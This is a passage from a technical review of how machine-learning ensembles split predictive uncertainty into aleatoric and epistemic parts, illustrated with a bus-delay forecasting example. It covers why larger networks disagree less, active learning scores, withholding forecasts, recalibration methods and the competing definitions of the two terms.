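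A separate experiment with ten ResNet-18 networks isolated the effect of training set size. Mutual information fell as data increased above about 1,000 training images, but below that it rose with more data and no longer distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones.

Part of the hole may come from the training schedule. Fellaji and Pennerath trained the simple networks for a fixed number of passes over the data, 100 on digits and 200 on CIFAR-10, so networks with few images received few weight updates. Ensemble members whose predictions are still nearly uniform will agree with one another. This could explain low epistemic uncertainty with little data, but it doesn't obviously explain why larger networks agree more.

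### Should larger networks disagree more?

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, repeated the test on three image collections with networks whose first hidden layer had between 128 and 2,048 units. Mutual information should have risen with each step up in network size. With deep ensembles, it rose in none of the comparisons on digits, 17% on house numbers and 15% on CIFAR-10.

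Their expectation about size comes from Bayesian linear regression. With p uncorrelated input features, n records, noise variance σ² and a prior variance of σ₀² for each weight, the average epistemic variance is

p / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

The epistemic variance rises with p and falls with n, but the formula keeps the prior for each weight fixed. If the prior variance shrinks in proportion to 1/p, as it does under standard weight initialization, the epistemic variance levels off as p grows. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) adds that many settings of the weights can produce the same function, so considerable uncertainty about the weights may remain even when the function is fully known. Ensemble disagreement that stays constant as networks grow would therefore not be alarming, but a steep fall with unchanged data is harder to justify.

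Fellaji and colleagues blame the way ensembles approximate the Bayesian posterior, not the formula for mutual information. They prove that under the exact posterior, mutual information cannot rise, on average, as independent records are added. With ensembles, it rose in 58% of the comparisons on CIFAR-10. They suspect regularisation in particular, because it can pull every ensemble member towards the same output when data are scarce.

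The proposed remedy, the "conflictual loss", biases each of the ten ensemble members towards a different class. In effect, it adds one fake example labelled with that class for every 20 real examples. This restored both expected trends in at least 96% of comparisons, and accuracy stayed similar. On CIFAR-10, average mutual information rose from 0.102 to 0.507, and the score for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 0.69 to 0.74. On digits, that score fell from 0.88 to 0.86, and on all three datasets mutual information became slightly or clearly worse at flagging wrong answers.

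Even with the trends restored, the new number doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. The number of fake examples grows in proportion to the number of real ones, so their influence never fades. For an image whose label is certain, a perfectly trained member would still give its favoured category a probability of 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. Across the ten members, this produces about 0.10 nats of mutual information, even with unlimited data.

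Training ensemble members to disagree can also make their predictions worse. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied nearly 600 ensembles and found that encouraging disagreement helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Most predictions from large networks are confident and correct, so pushing the networks to disagree mostly makes good predictions worse. The best ensembles they found had accurate members that disagreed little. Some of the decline in disagreement as networks grow is therefore justified, because larger networks are often more accurate.

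### One wide network as an average of many

Kirsch attributes the collapse to "implicit ensembling". A wide network adds up contributions from many units. If groups of those units behave like small networks, the final layer already averages their predictions, so two wide networks will disagree much less than two of those groups would.

He first built the explicit version, an ensemble of ten members, each itself an ensemble. As these sub-ensembles grew, the ten members' average predictions moved closer together, though the data stayed the same. If the individual networks are independent and their predictions have variance s², the average of K networks has variance s²/K. With ten networks in each member, the 4 a.m. disagreement of 26.4 would fall to 2.6.

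In classification, the disagreement that disappears between members turns up in the noise estimate. Suppose each individual network is equally likely to predict a 10% or a 90% chance of a late bus. With many members, each an average of K such networks, the entropy formulas give:

| Networks inside each member (K) | Average entropy | Mutual information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
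| 2 | 0.509 | 0.184 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.069 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.660 | 0.033 | 0.693 |

The company knows no more about the bus in the last row than in the first, but the epistemic estimate is eleven times smaller.

Kirsch also found that epistemic uncertainty collapses in wider networks, from simple ones to large image classifiers, and developed a way to split a large trained network into sub-networks that disagree. This recovered some of the missing uncertainty, as implicit ensembling predicts. But the result supports that explanation less strongly than it may seem, because a search for sub-networks that disagree will usually find some. A stronger test would be to check whether the recovered disagreement is largest where the full network is wrong.

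Better support comes from random-feature regression, in which only the last layer learns. With D random features, N training examples and Gaussian features, *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* gives the disagreement at an input x as

r(x)² · C / (D − N − 1)

Here r(x)² is the Bayesian uncertainty of an infinitely wide model and C measures how complicated the fitted function is, and neither depends on the width D. With 100 training examples, widening the members from 200 features to 1,000 divides the disagreement by nine but leaves the Bayesian uncertainty unchanged. For very wide members, the disagreement falls in proportion to 1/D, as it would if each network averaged independent parts. For more realistic features, the paper found that disagreement and Bayesian uncertainty also varied differently across the inputs, so rescaling the disagreement would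 not correct the estimate.

This formula may also explain Fellaji and Pennerath's ridge. The denominator is smallest when D is just larger than N, so disagreement peaks where a model has barely enough capacity to fit every training example. With more data, the peak moves to larger models, which would make the ridge diagonal. Digits are easy to fit, so perhaps every network in the grid was already past the peak on that dataset.

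Similar evidence comes from research on double descent, in which test error rises near this fitting threshold and then falls again as networks grow. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) shows that the variance of random-feature models can become infinite at the threshold even without label noise. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), the test loss of image classifiers trained with some random labels peaked at the threshold, but the loss of an ensemble's averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

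*Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) separates the sources of error in a similar simplified model. Beyond the threshold, the variance due to random initialisation keeps shrinking as the model grows, but the bias and the variance due to the choice of training data stay constant. A deep ensemble measures only the variance due to initialisation, so its disagreement can approach zero in this model while the other two errors do not shrink.

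### Language models

In language models, disagreement between ensemble members shrinks with model size, but the errors shrink faster. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared models of similar size within several families. They call the error that averaging the members removes the "visible" part of the epistemic error, and the error that remains in the averaged prediction the "invisible" part.

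Both parts followed power laws. In one family trained on web text, the visible part scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.162, and the invisible part as the number of parameters to the power −0.240. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore cut the visible part by 31% and the invisible part by 42%, raising the ratio of visible to invisible by about a fifth. The visible share grew with size in all six model series, but its exact value is uncertain because nobody knows how much of a language model's loss is irreducible.

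This fall in disagreement differs from the collapse that Fellaji and Pennerath describe. Their large networks lacked data, so extra size did little to reduce ignorance. Larger language models predicted better because they had abundant text and the smaller ones had too little capacity to learn from it. Independent averaging inside each network also explains the figures poorly. If the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, such averaging should make a tenfold increase in parameters cut disagreement by 68%, more than twice the measured fall. Averaging may still contribute, but a language model's parts are probably far from independent.

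Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much disagreement survives when members share part of their training, a cheaper design that resembles shared trunks and pretrained starting weights. On small models that predict text one character at a time, the share lost was about

0.857 · (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Ensemble members that share the first half of training disagree 63% less than fully independent members. Disagreement falls by another factor of two to four if the members differ only in LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a nearly finished model. A penalty that pushed the members apart raised their disagreement but made each one worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

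### What a few members cannot represent

Another explanation is the number of ensemble members. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the entropy formulas can't produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic values from a finite ensemble.

Suppose an ensemble has two members that predict whether a bus will be "late" or "on time". The first is certain that the bus will be late, and the second gives "on time" a probability of s. The aleatoric estimate is half the second member's entropy, H(s)/2. The averaged forecast gives "on time" a probability of s/2, so the total uncertainty is H(s/2).

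| Second member's probability of "on time" | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.163 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.347 | 0.216 |
| 90% | 0.163 | 0.526 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 |

This pair of predictions has the lowest possible aleatoric estimate for its total. If both members were unsure, their probabilities of "late" could move further apart without changing the average, and the average entropy would fall. This remains possible until one member is completely certain. Small totals therefore come with even smaller epistemic estimates, and the epistemic estimate can equal the aleatoric one only once s reaches two thirds.

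Larger ensembles have the same limitation in a milder form. If all five members of an ensemble are certain, their average forecast is 100% when they agree and 80% when one dissents. An average of 95% requires at least one unsure member, whose entropy counts as noise. With N members, the region of impossible values extends to an aleatoric estimate of log(2)/N. The last column below follows from the same formulas for two categories.

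| Members | log(2)/N, in nats | Aleatoric must exceed epistemic when the averaged forecast is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.139 | about 93% |
| 10 | 0.069 | about 98% |

Christensen and colleagues prove the shape of the boundary for two categories and any number of members. For three or more categories, the shape is a conjecture supported by simulations. They also prove, for any number of categories, which totals are possible when the aleatoric estimate is exactly zero, and that log(2)/N is the largest aleatoric value on the curves they believe form the boundary.

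The researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits with EfficientNets, image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters. The predictions stayed within the boundary. As the networks grew, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both shrank, and more images had estimates near zero, where the aleatoric estimate must be larger. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks, and it rose when the researchers added members to the ensemble.

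With five members and two categories, the epistemic share can be at most 34% when the averaged forecast is 98%, and 22% when it is 99.8%. This ceiling alone could bring a very confident ensemble close to the observed 20%. But it doesn't explain why an ensemble would fall well below the ceiling, and Christensen and colleagues accept that the collapse has other causes.

Christensen and colleagues withheld three categories from training, and the larger networks were better at detecting images from those categories despite the smaller share. The aleatoric estimate often detected them better than the epistemic one. Adding ensemble members improved detection with both estimates but did not clearly reduce their entanglement.

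### The bias from averaging too few members

Small ensembles also underestimate disagreement on average, even when an ensemble of that size could produce the correct value. This happens because the members tend to lie closer to their own average than to the average of all the networks that training could have produced. For variances, dividing by N − 1 instead of N corrects this bias exactly if the members are independent. Without the correction, the measured variance averages 50% of the true variance with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten.

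Mutual information has the same downward bias but no exact multiplier. In the example with networks at 10% or 90%, the true value is 0.368 nats. Ensembles of two, five and ten networks report 0.184, 0.299 and 0.335 on average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply by N/(N − 1), which works when the members' predictions are close together. Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, which leaves out each member in turn:

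corrected value = N · (value with all members) − (N − 1) · (average value with one member left out)

For five members in the example, this gives 0.374 on average, within 2% of the true value. It needs no extra predictions, but Christensen and colleagues warn that it can fail when there are few members or the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. It also can't recover disagreement that the training procedure never produces. When the disagreement is small and the number of members is fixed, the bias removes a similar fraction of the disagreement for small and large networks, so it is a poor explanation for a decline with network size.

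### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true together, but they make different predictions:

| Cause of the agreement | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Larger networks have learned more | Their actual error falls along with their disagreement |
| Each wide network averages its parts | A wide network's prediction matches the average of many narrow ones, input by input |
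| Networks have moved past the fitting threshold | Disagreement peaks where they can just fit every record, and the peak moves as data grow |
| Regularisation pulls members together | Weaker penalties restore disagreement at every size |
| The ensemble has too few members | More members raise the epistemic share, mainly for confident classifications |

An artificial regression problem would distinguish between most of these explanations. The researcher knows the true function and so can measure the actual error, and variance, unlike entropy, has no upper limit. Fellaji and colleagues tested only classifiers and leave open whether their results extend to regression. Disagreement also shrinks with width in random-feature regression, so entropy's upper limit can't be the whole explanation.

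The researcher would train, say, 50 members at each of several widths and dataset sizes, and divide by N − 1 when calculating the variance. Each network would train until it stopped improving, which the fixed schedules in the heatmaps didn't guarantee. If disagreement fell with width while the error of the averaged prediction stayed the same, neither better learning nor a shortage of members could explain the drop. Comparing the widest network with an average of narrow ones would test whether implicit ensembling caused it, and repeating the runs without a weight penalty would test whether regularisation did. Retraining on fresh datasets would show whether the uncertainty from the choice of records had stayed constant, as *Double Trouble in Double Descent* predicts.

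Comparing the members with networks of a different design would test whether they agree because they share one. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that slightly altered copies of a language model can agree closely even when the model is wrong, and recommends comparing models from different families. For the 2 a.m. bus, the company could keep its existing networks, whose curves continue in a straight line beyond the data, and add others whose curves level off. If the two kinds disagreed, the original members' agreement would have come from their shared architecture. If they agreed, the company would still need data from night journeys to find out whether they were right.

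## Decisions that use the split, and whether two categories are enough

The bus company has to choose which night journeys to record first. Until the records arrive, its dispatchers have to decide which forecasts to publish. Researchers wanted separate estimates of noise and ignorance for decisions like these. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the ideal score for each decision, meaning the one that somebody who knew the true distributions would use:

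| Decision | Ideal score |
|---|---|
| Withhold the forecasts with the largest expected errors | Total uncertainty |
| Withhold the forecasts that a perfect model would improve most | Epistemic uncertainty |
| Flag inputs from an unfamiliar source | How much more common the input is in that source than in the familiar one |
| Choose one more example to label | Expected fall in the retrained model's error over all inputs |

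Only the second decision calls for epistemic uncertainty alone. Paplhám and colleagues also compared fourteen methods on datasets with several human labels per example, such as CIFAR-10H. Some methods that ranked near the top on one task ranked near the bottom on another. Each task's ranking was stable across random seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

### Choosing what to label

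The best-known labelling rule is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which picks the example with the highest mutual information. For a regression ensemble whose members all predict the same variance, its score is approximately

½ log(1 + disagreement / noise)

so an example scores highly when the disagreement is large compared with the noise. *CAAL* proposes a different discount for noise. It rescales both estimates to run from 0 to 1 over the unlabelled examples and scores each example by

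(rescaled disagreement) · (1 − rescaled noise)^β

with β = 1 by default. The next table adds snowy mornings to the bus company's rush-hour and 4 a.m. forecasts. Its last row treats the disagreement E as a correct Gaussian belief about the mean. With noise A, one new record then lowers the variance of that belief by E²/(E + A).

| | Rush hour | 4 a.m. | Snowy mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 64 | 5 | 100 |
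| Disagreement | 0.4 | 26.4 | 30 |
| Total uncertainty | 64.4 | 31.4 | 130 |
| BALD score | 0.003 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| CAAL score | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Fall in variance from one record | 0.002 | 22.2 | 6.9 |

Selecting by total uncertainty or by disagreement would pick the snowy mornings, although the company would learn about three times as much from a 4 a.m. record. BALD ranks all three correctly. The CAAL rule also picks 4 a.m., but it always gives the noisiest candidate a score of zero, however high that candidate's epistemic uncertainty is.

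Unlike the ideal score, none of these scores depends on how often an input occurs. The ideal score for a 4 a.m. record is higher if that bus runs every night than if it runs once a year.

*CAAL* tested the rules on properties of airborne particles that are expensive to measure. In the first test, training started with 100 simulated pollution scenarios and added 30 more in each of 20 rounds. The second test used measurements of the coatings on soot particles around Beijing. For each rule, the table gives the best R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain) and the share of the training data needed to match an ensemble trained on all of it.

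| Rule | Simulation, best R² | Simulation, data needed | Beijing, best R² | Beijing, data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.731 | 68% | 0.723 | 71% |
| Total uncertainty | 0.725 | 71% | 0.729 | 84% |
| Disagreement | 0.737 | 61% | 0.719 | 62% |
| BALD | 0.741 | 58% | 0.714 | 65% |
| CAAL rule | 0.762 | 54% | 0.734 | 62% |

On both datasets, all three rules that use the split needed fewer labels than the rule based on total uncertainty. The evidence that they improve final accuracy is weaker. On the Beijing data, total uncertainty reached a higher R² than BALD or disagreement. In the simulation, training on all the data gave an R² of 0.697, below the best result with randomly chosen examples. Reporting the best of many rounds favours lucky results, so gaps of one or two hundredths may be due to chance.

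The training loss mattered too. *CAAL* trains the mean on squared error and lets the variance output influence the shared layers only weakly. With the ordinary NLL, its labelling rule did no better than random choice in the simulation, and both reached 0.730. A rule that ignored disagreement and chose the least noisy examples did worst, with 0.618.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* examines why BALD works even though mutual information is a poor guide to how much is left to learn. In the active-learning experiments it considers, total entropy tended to better estimate how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, but BALD chose more useful examples. The paper attributes this to active learning adding only a few labels at a time, which makes the gain from the next observation matter more.

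### Withholding a forecast

A dispatcher who wants the published forecasts to have the smallest possible average error should rank them by total uncertainty and doesn't need the split. The rush-hour forecast, with a total variance of 64.4, should be withheld before the 4 a.m. forecast, with a total of 31.4, even though nearly all the rush-hour variance is noise.

The split becomes useful if the dispatcher can refer a case to somebody better informed, such as a driver who knows the night route. The driver can't predict rush-hour traffic better than the network, but may be able to correct the 4 a.m. forecast. The relevant quantity is regret, the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. The variance of the predicted means and mutual information are both estimates of it.

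Paplhám and colleagues prove a result that connects the two aims. Suppose the company wants to publish as many forecasts as possible while keeping both their average error and their average regret below set limits. The best rule publishes a forecast when

(1 − λ) · A + λ · E ≤ τ

where A and E are the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. The weight λ lies between ½ and 1 and, like the threshold τ, depends on the limits. At λ = ½ the rule uses total uncertainty, and at λ = 1 it uses only epistemic uncertainty. In the bus example, the 4 a.m. forecast becomes the first to withhold once λ exceeds 0.69.

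Paplhám and colleagues also use the theorem to test the split, by checking how closely weighted combinations of a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates can match the best achievable trade-offs between coverage, error and regret. Correct estimates pass this test even if they are strongly correlated, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues treated strong correlation as a sign of failure in their benchmark.

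The formula for uncertainty has to suit the decision as well, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* recommends. Two forecasts with three categories show why:

| Forecast | Early | On time | Late | Entropy | Chance that the likeliest category is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.950 | 40% |

A company should withhold forecast A if it pays a fixed penalty for each wrong category, and forecast B if it scores its probabilities with the logarithmic penalty. In both cases the company is using total uncertainty, so separating noise from ignorance would not determine which forecast to withhold.

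### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Detecting inputs from an unfamiliar source is a different problem, because the ideal score doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose night journeys make up 0.1% of the company's records and 5% of journeys in another city. Night journeys are then 50 times as common in the other city, and ranking journeys by this ratio is the best possible way to tell the two sources apart. The ratio doesn't depend on how long journeys take, so it can be high for a 2 a.m. journey that is easy to predict because the roads are empty, and low for the company's familiar evening journeys, even though its forecasts underestimate them by five minutes.

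Developers can't know in advance how common each input will be in a new source, so they use substitutes such as ensemble disagreement. Disagreement can be one warning sign, but its advantage over the aleatoric estimate depends on the data and the model, as the contrast between the ImageNet benchmark and the medical scans showed. A direct measure of distance from the training inputs is closer to the ideal score, though a dispatcher can't tell from it how large the forecast error will be.

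### Scaling the two parts separately

Some methods use the split to improve the total uncertainty estimate. An ensemble's noise and ignorance estimates can be wrong by different amounts, or in opposite directions. With too much regularisation, for instance, the members tend to predict too much noise and disagree too little. Multiplying the total by one constant can't correct both errors.

*JUCAL* fits two constants for a classification ensemble that is already trained:

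1. Divide every member's logits by c₁. A larger c₁ makes each member less confident.
2. Multiply each member's distance from the average logits by c₂. A larger c₂ makes the members disagree more.
3. Convert the logits to probabilities and average them.
4. Try a grid of values and keep the pair that gives the lowest NLL on held-out examples.

Suppose two members predict whether a bus will be late, and their logits for "late" exceed those for "on time" by 1 and 3. The averaged probability of "late" is 84%. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the differences become −1 and 5, and the average falls to 63%. If both differences had been 2, the forecast would have stayed at 88%. So c₂ reduces confidence only where the members disagree. Ordinary temperature scaling applies a single constant to the averaged prediction, so with two categories it can't change which of two forecasts is more uncertain.

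*JUCAL* tested the method on language models that sort texts into categories, using six tasks, each with all or a tenth of the training data, for twelve datasets in total. For ensembles of 50, the method gave a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all twelve. Across the experiments, it reduced NLL by up to 15% and shortened the list of categories needed to include the correct one with high probability, usually 99%, by up to 20%. On most datasets, five recalibrated members did better than 50 temperature-scaled ones. Part of the gain may not need the second constant, because scaling each member before averaging also shortened the lists and improved the ranking of uncertain texts.

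The constants take only minutes to fit on an ordinary processor, but *JUCAL* notes that its experiments used rather large held-out sets. The experiments also used the same examples to select the ensemble members.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, apply the same idea to regression. Their interval is

prediction ± (γ₁ · noise width + γ₂ · ignorance width)

where the widths may differ above and below the prediction. The procedure has four steps:

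1. Train an ensemble, in the main version by fitting copies of the best model to resampled data. Use the median prediction as the forecast and the spread of the predictions as the ignorance width.
2. Train another model to predict the range of the forecast's errors on the training data, and use that range as the noise width.
3. For each candidate ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁, find the smallest γ₁ whose intervals contain the required share of held-out outcomes, such as 95%.
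4. Choose the ratio with the lowest quantile loss on held-out data. This proper scoring rule penalises both wide intervals and missed outcomes.

Suppose the bus company's estimated widths, and the margins it needs to reach the right coverage, are as follows:

| | Noise width | Ignorance width | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush hour | 16 | 1 | 18 |
| 4 a.m. | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Setting γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 2 gives both margins exactly. A single constant multiplying the sum of the widths can't, because a constant chosen to give 18 minutes at rush hour gives only 4.2 minutes at 4 a.m., and one chosen to give 5 minutes at 4 a.m. gives 21.3 at rush hour.

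Azizi and colleagues tested the method on 17 real datasets, dividing each at random ten times into 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. They compared it with two baselines, each of which calibrated only one of the two parts. The combined intervals kept the required coverage and were on average 28.3% narrower than one baseline's and 17.5% narrower than the other's. Combining a deep ensemble with a different noise estimate gave similar improvements.

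The main experiments used the same held-out data to choose the ratio and set the coverage. A stricter version divides these data in two, which gives stronger guarantees but leaves fewer examples for each step. Even then, coverage is guaranteed only on average. Azizi and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can use limited data to guarantee coverage at every input unless its intervals are infinitely wide. If fewer than one held-out journey in a thousand starts at 4 a.m., those journeys barely affect either constant, and the held-out data can't be used to check the ignorance width at 2 a.m.

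Better intervals don't show that the "noise" part measures noise or that the "ignorance" part measures ignorance. Swapping the two labels in *CLEAR*'s formula would also swap the best constants, leaving the intervals unchanged. The noise width comes from the forecast's errors, so it can include bias, such as the five-minute error in the evening. Azizi and colleagues point out that if one estimate fails, the ratio compensates by giving more weight to the other. They treat the ratio as meaningful when both estimates are correct apart from their scale, but good coverage can't confirm that they are.

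The classification method has a similar limitation. In the two-member example, raising c₂ from 1 to 3 increases mutual information from 0.05 to 0.35 nats but also lowers average entropy from 0.39 to 0.31 nats. The constant meant for ignorance therefore also changes the noise estimate, although nothing about the bus has changed.

### A definition that starts from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes replacing the two terms with quantities derived from a particular decision. It finds that earlier work uses each term for several quantities, which can differ widely. "Aleatoric uncertainty" has meant the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the test data, the average entropy of the individual models, or the entropy that a prediction would retain after unlimited data. "Epistemic uncertainty" has meant uncertainty about the model's parameters, mutual information,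 or how much unlimited data would reduce a prediction's entropy.

The alternative starts with a set of possible actions and a loss for each combination of action and outcome. Uncertainty is the loss that a decision-maker expects, given their beliefs, from the action they think best. This is again the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is log loss.

Suppose a dispatcher must decide whether to hold a connecting bus for an incoming bus that may be late. Holding it needlessly gives a loss of 2, and letting it leave before a late bus arrives gives a loss of 10. The dispatcher thinks the chance of lateness is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, so the average is 30%. Holding has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and leaving has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The dispatcher therefore holds the bus, and the uncertainty is the expected loss of that choice, 1.4.

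Unlimited records would reveal which chance is right:

| True chance of lateness | Cost of holding | Cost of leaving | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.0 | Leave |
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 | Hold |

The expected cost would then be 1.0, so 0.4 of the original 1.4 is reducible and 1.0 is not. A single record would not lower the expected cost, however. It would move the estimated chance of lateness to 43% or 24%, and the dispatcher would hold the bus at either estimate because holding has the lower expected cost whenever the chance exceeds one in six. If a missed connection cost 100 instead of 10, even unlimited records would not lower the expected cost, because the dispatcher would hold the bus regardless of the records. Mutual information is 0.10 nats throughout, because it doesn't depend on these costs.

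With this account, a company can work out what information is worth for a particular choice, but only if it knows the costs and has reasonably accurate beliefs. The paper acknowledges that costs can be hard to specify and that a model's own uncertainty doesn't show whether to trust it, so testing against outside data remains essential. A forecast may also serve thousands of passengers with different costs, and the company can't calculate a separate uncertainty for each.

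### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci list nine schools of thought in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025). One defines epistemic uncertainty as disagreement about the outcome, and another as the number of models still plausible. These are the two sides of the dispute over mutual information. A third defines it as distance from the training data, so epistemic uncertainty depends on which journeys the learner has seen.

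Researchers disagree about whether error from an overly simple model is aleatoric or epistemic. If a straight line can't follow the rush-hour peaks, some count the remaining error as aleatoric, because more data won't help that type of model. Others count it as epistemic, because a more flexible model would remove it.

Kirchhof and colleagues also discuss chatbots, which can gather new information during a conversation. If a passenger asks how long a journey will take without naming the route, the uncertainty is irreducible given that question, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking which route the passenger means. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough labels but ask researchers to state exactly which uncertainty they mean and what task it serves.

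Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that whether a disagreement counts as epistemic or aleatoric can depend on what a company deploys. In the earlier ensemble, half the members give a 99% chance of lateness and half give 1%, a disagreement of 0.637 nats. If the company will deploy one member but hasn't chosen which, the disagreement is uncertainty about that choice and counts as epistemic. If it deploys the ensemble's average, no choice remains, and the disagreement becomes part of the 50% forecast's entropy of 0.693 nats, which researchers conventionally call aleatoric.

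Disagreement between ensemble members can even help. When Alamri and colleagues average the ensemble's risk over possible training sets, disagreement appears with a minus sign, because for members of a given quality, more variety improves the average. They conclude that a formula's role depends on what the company treats as the model, so no formula is epistemic in itself.

That conclusion is correct for the terms in the formula, but deploying the forecast doesn't change the bus itself. If aleatoric uncertainty means the spread that remains when the true distribution is known, publishing the average doesn't make the 0.637 nats of disagreement aleatoric. The example is a reason not to call the entropy of a deployed forecast "aleatoric" by default.

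Alamri and colleagues also disagree with Jiménez and colleagues, who treat bias as a part of epistemic uncertainty that current methods miss. Alamri and colleagues treat it as an external check, because only somebody who knows the truth can calculate it. On either view, the company needs evidence from outside the ensemble to find its five-minute evening error.

### The case for keeping the distinction

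Sale and others defend the two categories in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and others attribute the difficulties to the limitations of current mathematical frameworks. They also accept that what counts as epistemic depends on the modelling assumptions, so examples of uncertainty changing category don't refute their position.

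Much of the experimental evidence fits this defence. To show that a network's noise estimate is wrong, a researcher needs another value to compare it with. The repeated labels in CIFAR-10H provide that value, along with a separate measure of the network's error. Noise and error can therefore be distinct and measurable even when an ensemble fails to separate them.

Some conflicts between definitions also disappear once researchers state their assumptions. For example, whether a straight line's error is reducible depends on whether the company is willing to replace the line. The decision-based account still separates reducible from irreducible uncertainty, but defines both relative to a loss function, a learning method and a way of collecting data. The theorem about withholding forecasts gives stronger support for using two categories. It shows that once the company has fixed its penalty, the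 true aleatoric and epistemic values are enough to find the best trade-off between error and regret.

The case for calling the split indispensable is strongest when the company can do something about epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, as when it refers a night forecast to an experienced driver. The case is weaker for ordinary abstention, where total uncertainty is enough. Two categories can also be too few for choosing a remedy. The evening and 4 a.m. forecasts both have epistemic uncertainty, but the evening forecasts need a network that fits the existing records better, while the 4 a.m. forecasts need more records.
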